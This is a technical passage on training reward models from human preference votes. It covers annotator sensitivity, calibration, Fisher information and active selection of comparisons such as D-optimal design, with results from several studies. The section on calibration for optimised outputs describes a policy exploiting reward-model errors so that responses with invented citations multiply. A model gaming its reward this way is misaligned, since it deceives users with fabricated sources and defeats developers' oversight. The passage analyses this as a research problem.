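Detecting the two kinds of gain takes very different amounts of data. In the example with slopes of 1.5 and 0.2, about 200 test votes would be enough to detect the benefit of knowing who votes, if the slopes are already well estimated. Detecting the benefit for anonymous votes would take about 16,000. MultiPref has some 42,000 votes in total, so a test set with a fifth of them, about 8,400, would be more than large enough for the first but too small for the second. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, the confidence intervals for the differences in loss between two training set-ups included zero even with 11,535 test pairs.

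### Where the probabilities matter

Calibration affects decisions that use more than the order of two responses, such as those that apply a threshold to the predicted probability. Suppose a developer accepts a machine's preference label when the reward model gives it a probability of at least 95%, and sends the rest to people. With the single slope from the example, a pair with a gap of 6 gets 98% and passes, so the developer expects a random annotator to disagree with 2 in 100 such labels, but the actual number is 12.

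Pairwise votes determine only the differences between rewards, so pairwise calibration is not enough to judge a single response by its score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a trusted threshold for acceptable responses. Its method adds labels that rate individual responses as good, normal or bad. These labels fix the level of the scores, as Arena's "both bad" votes do.

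When rewards are combined, differences in annotators' slopes, or sensitivities, can change which response wins. Suppose response A is better than B by 1 on helpfulness, and B is better than A by 1.5 on safety. With equal weights, B should win by 0.5. If the safety annotators are only half as sensitive as the helpfulness annotators, the safety model learns a gap of 0.75, and A wins by 0.25. Fitting a temperature to each model would not help, because both can already be perfectly calibrated on their own votes. Estimating the sensitivities on a common scale would help, but that requires some annotators who judge both helpfulness and safety.

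The size of reward gaps also affects how strongly reinforcement learning optimises the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength τ, so a developer can compensate for a uniform error by tuning τ. An error that differs between kinds of prompt is harder to correct this way, because it makes the optimisation too strong on some and too weak on others. In a reinforcement-learning test by Raj, training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training with the corrected reward remained stable. Since a smaller slope acts like a larger τ, a stronger penalty might also have provided part of that benefit.

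### Calibration on an optimised model's outputs

A reward model can be well calibrated on the collected pairs but wrong about the responses that training later produces. Suppose 1% of the original language model's responses contain invented citations, and the reward model scores those responses 3 points too high. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the mistake hardly affects the ECE. With τ = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of these responses by about 20 (e^3), and their share grows from 1% to 17%. With τ = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by about 400, and the share reaches 80%.

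Liu and colleagues describe this as a policy exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, and give it as a reason for penalizing the policy for moving too far from the original model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that the distribution of rewards shifts during training, so a calibration curve fitted at the start goes out of date. Annotator terms do not help, because the error is in the reward, not the votes.

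The developer can only find out by collecting new votes on the current model's outputs. About 500 votes on pairs with a predicted gap of 1 would estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1, enough to detect serious overconfidence. A new temperature would then make the predictions less confident on average, but responses with invented citations would still get the highest scores until the developer retrained the reward model on votes against them.

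## Which comparisons carry information

A developer who can choose which pairs to label and which annotators label them may need fewer votes to train an equally good reward model. Active learning methods use the votes collected so far to choose which to collect next. Many of them compare possible votes by their Fisher information, which depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### Learning about the quality gap

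Suppose that an annotator with sensitivity θ compares two responses to a prompt with discrimination a. The annotator picks the better one with probability p = σ(aθd). Let y be 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the vote's log-likelihood with respect to the gap d is aθ(y − p). Its average is zero, and its average square is the Fisher information. Since a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), this gives

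information about d = (aθ)² p(1 − p)

The table gives the information in one vote for three values of the combined slope aθ.

| Quality gap | Slope 2 | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

When two responses are equally good, one vote with a slope of 2 carries as much information as 16 votes with a slope of 0.5. When their quality differs by 2, it carries only 1.4 times as much as one such vote. Paying extra for discerning annotators therefore makes sense mainly on close pairs, and only on prompts that let them use their judgment. If the prompt is a greeting with a discrimination of 0.25, an annotator with a θ of 2 has a combined slope of 0.5, and the information in their vote on an equal pair falls from 1.00 to 0.06.

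Beyond a gap of about 2.2, the less sensitive annotator's vote gives more information about the size of the gap. An annotator with a slope of 2 picks the better response 98% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.8% at a gap of 3, so the votes hardly distinguish the two gaps. With a slope of 0.5, the rate rises from 73% to 82%. A developer who only wants to know which response is better should still prefer the more sensitive annotator at every gap.

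### Learning about the annotator

The table compares this with the information about θ, which is still d²p(1 − p). Both are calculated for an annotator with θ = 1 and a prompt with a discrimination of 1.

| Quality gap | Information about the gap | Information about the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

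A vote between equally good responses gives no information about the annotator, and a vote between very unequal ones gives little, because almost everyone gets it right. The most informative gap is about 2.4 divided by θ, or 2.4 for an annotator with a θ of 1. Estimating this annotator's θ with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 57 votes at that gap, but about 425 at a gap of 0.5. The golden questions with a gap above 9 would give at most 0.01 units of Fisher information per vote about this annotator's θ.

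The pairs that are most informative about responses are least informative about annotators, so a developer needs both kinds. How many pairs to use for measuring annotators depends on how long they will stay. At a gap of 2, an annotator with a θ of 2 gets about 20 of 20 pairs right and one with a θ of 0.5 gets about 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart. If both will cast hundreds more votes, it is worth using 20 pairs on each to find out who should judge the close pairs, but this is never worthwhile for an Arena visitor who votes twice.

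### Close pairs and ambiguous prompts

Uncertainty sampling, a common and simple form of active learning, collects votes on the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. But a probability near 50% can result from either a small gap or a small slope.

Suppose two proofs have a quality gap of 0.2 and their prompt has a discrimination of 1, while two greetings have a gap of 2 and a discrimination of 0.1. For an ordinary annotator, the better response wins 55% of the votes in both cases, so uncertainty sampling rates the pairs equally. But a vote on the proofs gives 0.25 units of information about their quality gap, while a vote on the greetings gives 0.0025, so it would take a hundred votes on the greetings to get as much information as one vote on the proofs. Collecting more votes would not make the outcome for the greetings less uncertain, because their true win rate is 55%. If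 the developer only needs to predict votes, the two pairs are equally useful, but votes on the proofs are more useful for estimating quality on a common scale, for instance to rank generators.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built a simulation with a similar trap. They described each of 100 pairs by 15 numbers and made 60 easy to judge and 40 hard. They made the hard pairs by multiplying all 15 numbers by 0.15, which has the same effect on the votes as a prompt discrimination of 0.15. The hard pairs also resembled one another, so votes on them gave little information about the rest. Uncertainty sampling used most of its votes on the hard pairs. After 20,000 votes, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

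### D-optimal design

A reward model has many parameters, so a single number for the information in a vote is not enough. The usual simplification treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the outputs of a language model's last layer. Let z be the list of differences in these features between two responses. Each vote then adds

(aθ)² p(1 − p) z zᵀ

to a matrix M, where z zᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in z. The larger M is in some direction, the more precisely the votes determine the weights in that direction.

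D-optimal design chooses the votes that maximise the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights are likely to lie. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, and each vote provides 0.25 units of information about one of them. Ten votes on accuracy put 2.5 and 0 on the diagonal of M, so the determinant is zero and the weight on brevity could still be anything. Eight votes on accuracy and two on brevity give a determinant of 2 × 0.5 = 1. An even split gives 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, the largest possible value for ten votes.

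There is a shortcut for choosing the next vote, because adding one multiplies the determinant by

1 + (aθ)² p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z

The last factor is the current variance of the estimated gap for that pair. After eight votes on accuracy and two on brevity, another vote on accuracy would multiply the determinant by 1.125, and another on brevity would multiply it by 1.5. The rule favours pairs whose estimated gap is still uncertain, provided the annotator and the prompt are informative enough for a vote to help.

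The probabilities p depend on the weights, which are unknown at the start. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, avoid this problem by leaving out p(1 − p) and choosing pairs by their features alone. This lets them choose all the pairs before anyone votes, but it treats a vote with a predictable result as no less informative than a close one. They also prove that maximising the determinant minimises the largest uncertainty about any question in the pool, which extends a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz.

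### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep p(1 − p) in the formula and choose the annotator along with the pair. Their model gives each annotator a separate sensitivity for each subject. At every step, the method computes the determinant for each combination of pair and annotator, requests the comparison with the best value and refits the weights. They prove that the most sensitive annotator is not always the most informative, which agrees with the values for wide gaps above. They conclude that lawyers should not be the only people to judge legal answers. Lawyers are still the better choice, though, if the developer mainly wants to know which legal answer is correct.

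Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation with five features, 20 annotators with sensitivities between 0 and 2, and 10,000 candidate pairs. They measured the average distance between the estimated and true weights after 1,000 votes.

The test on real data used 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM's ratings, with annotators sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and 3,072 features from Gemma-7b-it. Each method could use 5,000 votes. Each method's reward model then picked one of the two to four recorded answers to each question, and its result was the average of the scores people had given to the chosen answers. The table shows results for batches of 50 and 100 votes, while the simulation figures are for one vote at a time.

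| What the method chooses | Error in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pair only | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random selection) | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both gave the best result in every column. In the simulation, most of the gain came from choosing pairs, and random selection did very badly. Even the best error is larger than it looks, because guessing zero for every weight would give an error of only 1.12. On PRISM, choosing only the pair was worse than random selection. The full method beat random selection by 1.0 points out of 100 with small batches and 0.5 with large ones. Batch size shouldn't affect random selection, but its score changed by 0.6 points between the two sizes, so the smaller lead is not very convincing even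 though it was statistically significant.

The gains were larger on parts of RewardBench. With batches of 50, the full method picked the better answer in 90.6% of the easy chat pairs, compared with 79.0% for random selection. On Python problems, the figures were 58.0% and 53.4%.

These results may overstate the benefit of the joint approach. The team estimated the sensitivities before the selection began and then held them fixed, so the 5,000 votes don't include those used to estimate the sensitivities. To fix the scale, they set every group's sensitivity on the first topic to 1. Doing this for one group would have been an arbitrary choice of scale, but doing it for all 14 assumes that they judge that topic equally well. PRISM also can't show how a different annotator would have judged the same pair.

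In a further simulation, Liu and colleagues added errors to the sensitivities used for the selection, and the method remained stable. However, the errors were all overestimates, so the simulation did not test cases where discerning annotators are rated as poor ones.

### Choosing pairs for a neural reward model

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied D-optimal design to a neural reward model whose features change during training. They computed the information from the features that enter the final layer of a network with three hidden layers. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. They used each selection rule to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from a sample of these, then retrained the network.

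One study compared eight rules for choosing pairs on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with responses from three language models and five runs per set-up. The D-optimal rules ranked responses to new prompts better than the others, and their results varied less between runs. The others included uncertainty sampling, BatchBALD (which picks pairs whose votes would reduce a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters) and a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules further, because the network could be trained on each batch before the next was chosen.

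A two-dimensional example shows why the rules differ. Uncertainty sampling mostly compared points with similar rewards. The rule that favors large reward gaps compared extreme points with many others, which covered a wide range but produced predictable votes. D-optimal design also spread its comparisons widely but avoided the most predictable ones, often comparing several points with the same anchor.

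As in the cross-prompt experiments, an existing reward model supplied all the votes, so annotator sensitivity did not vary. The study supports choosing pairs by Fisher information, but it does not test whether annotator or prompt terms improve the choice.

### When only the order matters

D-optimal design selects comparisons that make the estimated weights precise, which can waste votes if the developer only needs to know which response in each pair is better. Suppose the estimated gap is 1.5 ± 1 for a pair of essays and 0.1 ± 0.4 for a pair of proofs. The essays have the wider interval, but it lies entirely above zero, so their order is already clear. The interval for the proofs includes zero, so another vote on them would be more useful.

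Zhao and Jun turn this into a rule. They subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and request a vote on the pair with the largest result. The essays get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the proofs get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the next vote goes to the proofs. In theory, this rule can require far fewer votes than one that always picks the widest interval. Suppose there are 100 pairs with no shared features, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 votes, because it keeps requesting votes on all the pairs until the pair with the smallest gap is settled. The new rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

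They tested it on the recorded human votes in HH-RLHF, with features from Gemma 2 2B, batches of 50 and 50 random splits of the data. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the new rule, which stayed ahead of both. The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 other prompts, and two larger reward models also favoured the picks made with the new rule. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

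The stall probably occurs because D-optimal design keeps refining gaps whose sign is already settled, a point Zhao and Jun make in their argument about intervals. They attribute the stall to the design being non-adaptive, since it doesn't use the labels, but that is not quite right for their version, whose formula includes p(1 − p) at the current estimates. The continued refinement may also explain why Shen and colleagues did not report a stall, since they measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each prompt, which requires more precision than ordering the responses within recorded pairs.

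### Random selection is a strong rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the pairs come from the model being trained. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent collapses in one fragile case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges. Training on random pairs lowered the model's general benchmark scores by an average of about 10 points, with huge variation between runs, while training on actively selected pairs did not lower them.

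This is weaker evidence against information-based selection than the title suggests, because pairs with large gaps tend to have predictable votes. At a slope of 1, a vote gives 0.25 units of information about the gap when the gap is 0, but only 0.02 when it is 4. The extra computing time also matters less when each label requires an expert than when a cheap judge can provide it.

Real crowds are harder to learn from than simulated annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method for robot control that did well on most tasks when simulated annotators always chose the option with the higher true reward. In a test with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the active methods beat a version of itself that picked comparisons at random. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, which may be part of the reason, but no method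 predicted the crowd's labels well.

### Another vote or a new pair

If the features captured quality perfectly, a second vote on a pair would give as much information as a vote on a new pair with the same feature differences, so repeating questions could be the best plan. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that with n features, an optimal design never needs more than n(n + 1)/2 different questions, which is 15 for five features. For the 3,072 features of Gemma-7b-it, the limit is about 4.7 million, which is too high to matter in practice.

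Real responses also have qualities that the features miss. Suppose that these add a random amount with a variance of 2 to each quality gap, and that a single vote on a close pair estimates its gap with a variance of 4 (1 divided by 0.25). To estimate an average gap, a developer could use 1,000 votes in two ways:

- One vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives a variance of (2 + 4) / 1,000, or a standard error of 0.08.
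- Five votes on each of 200 pairs give (2 + 4/5) / 200, or a standard error of 0.12.

New pairs are better here than extra votes on the same pair because they average out the missed qualities as well as the annotators' noise. Extra votes are the better choice only when pairs are expensive to produce. If a new pair costs as much as two votes, for instance because an expert has to write the prompt, the best number of votes per pair rises to two.

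Relabelling to settle the order of one close pair is usually not worthwhile, because the number of votes needed grows with 1/d². The table shows roughly how many votes put the estimated gap two standard errors from zero.

| Quality gap | Slope 2 | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 404 | 1,604 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 68 |

After a 3-2 split, it makes sense to ask one annotator known to be discerning. If the split came from poor annotators judging responses that differ widely in quality, that annotator will probably choose the better one. If the responses are close in quality, a few more votes would not have settled the question, and the developer can move on.

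This calculation leaves out other uses of repeated labels, such as separating stable taste from random error. For these, a developer might collect several votes on each comparison in a small random sample and one vote on each of the rest.

### When the model behind the choice is wrong

The information in a vote is calculated from a formula that may be wrong. Suppose an annotator with a slope of 1 reports the opposite of their preference 5% of the time. When the two responses are equally good, the information in a vote falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20. At a gap of 4 it falls from 0.018 to 0.004, because a vote for the worse response is now more likely to be a slip than a sign of a smaller gap. The proportional error is largest for pairs with wide gaps, the same pairs that a sensitivity model would use to learn about annotators.

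The features can also be misleading. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, optimal designs for reward models often rely on local approximations, and nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that biases which cancel in a random sample may not cancel when the design selects the comparisons. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long essays by the same amount. The judge has no overall length bias on an even mix of prompts, so checking it on a random sample beforehand would not reveal a problem. But if the design requests mostly coding votes, the reward model will learn to favour length.

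Adaptive choice can also introduce bias that random assignment would prevent. If a system stops using annotators who start badly, it collects no more data on them, so the estimated sensitivities of those who were only unlucky stay too low.

The usual margins of error may also fail. Zhao and Jun's margin is valid only if earlier votes did not influence which pairs came next, so their main algorithm ends by collecting new votes on all the chosen questions and fits the final reward model to those votes alone. Liu and colleagues prove that their adaptive estimates have the expected precision in large samples, but only if the formula is right and the sensitivities are known.

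### A warning from school essays

Education researchers have already had trouble with adaptive comparisons. In comparative judgement, examiners compare pupils' essays or other work in pairs, and a statistical model turns the results into a scale. Adaptive versions mostly pair essays that seem close in quality because those comparisons should give more information, just as questions matched to a pupil's ability do in adaptive tests. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, notes that test designers usually use this benefit to justify a shorter test with the same reliability.

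Advocates of adaptive pairing reported very high reliability from few comparisons, which would mean that nearly all the variation in the scores reflected real differences. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate reliability estimates. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

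Adaptive pairing can amplify the effect of early luck on scores. An essay that wins three quarters of its comparisons against average essays gets a score of 1.1 (the log-odds of 75%). In an adaptive system, an essay that wins early is compared with other early winners. If their estimated scores average 0.8, the same record gives a score of 1.9. If all the essays are equally good, the early winners were merely lucky, but the scores still spread out as though the essays differed in quality.

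According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper still describes adaptive schemes as more efficient, so part of the problem is how their precision is reported.

The danger for preference data is greatest when each score is based on a few votes, as with individual responses or occasional annotators. A reward model shares its weights across many pairs, which should reduce the danger. In either case, a developer can check accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs chosen at random. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference from adaptively collected votes with varied annotators as a largely open problem.

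### Compared with a plain ensemble

An ensemble of reward models is a simpler way to choose pairs, and it avoids part of uncertainty sampling's mistake without any prompt or annotator terms. Suppose that five reward models each give response A a 50% chance of winning on a greeting, while on a proof they give it 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The average is 50% for both pairs. All five models predict that votes on the greeting will be evenly split, so another vote there would add little information. Their predictions for the proof differ, and a vote would help to show which model is right.

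A joint model has the most to offer in choosing the annotator, which an ensemble can't do. But nobody seems to have shown that a joint model's estimates lead to better choices than a plain ensemble's. The dual method has annotator terms, but the study did not compare it with an ensemble. Shen and colleagues included a competing Bayesian method but no differences between annotators, and Zhao and Jun included neither.

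MultiPref would allow a fairly direct test, because a selection method could choose between a crowdworker's vote and an expert's vote on the same pair and receive the vote that person actually gave. The votes used to estimate annotators' sensitivities should count towards the budget. Twenty votes for each of the 227 annotators would use about 4,500 of the dataset's 42,000, and the joint model would have to make up for those votes before it could beat an ensemble or random selection.
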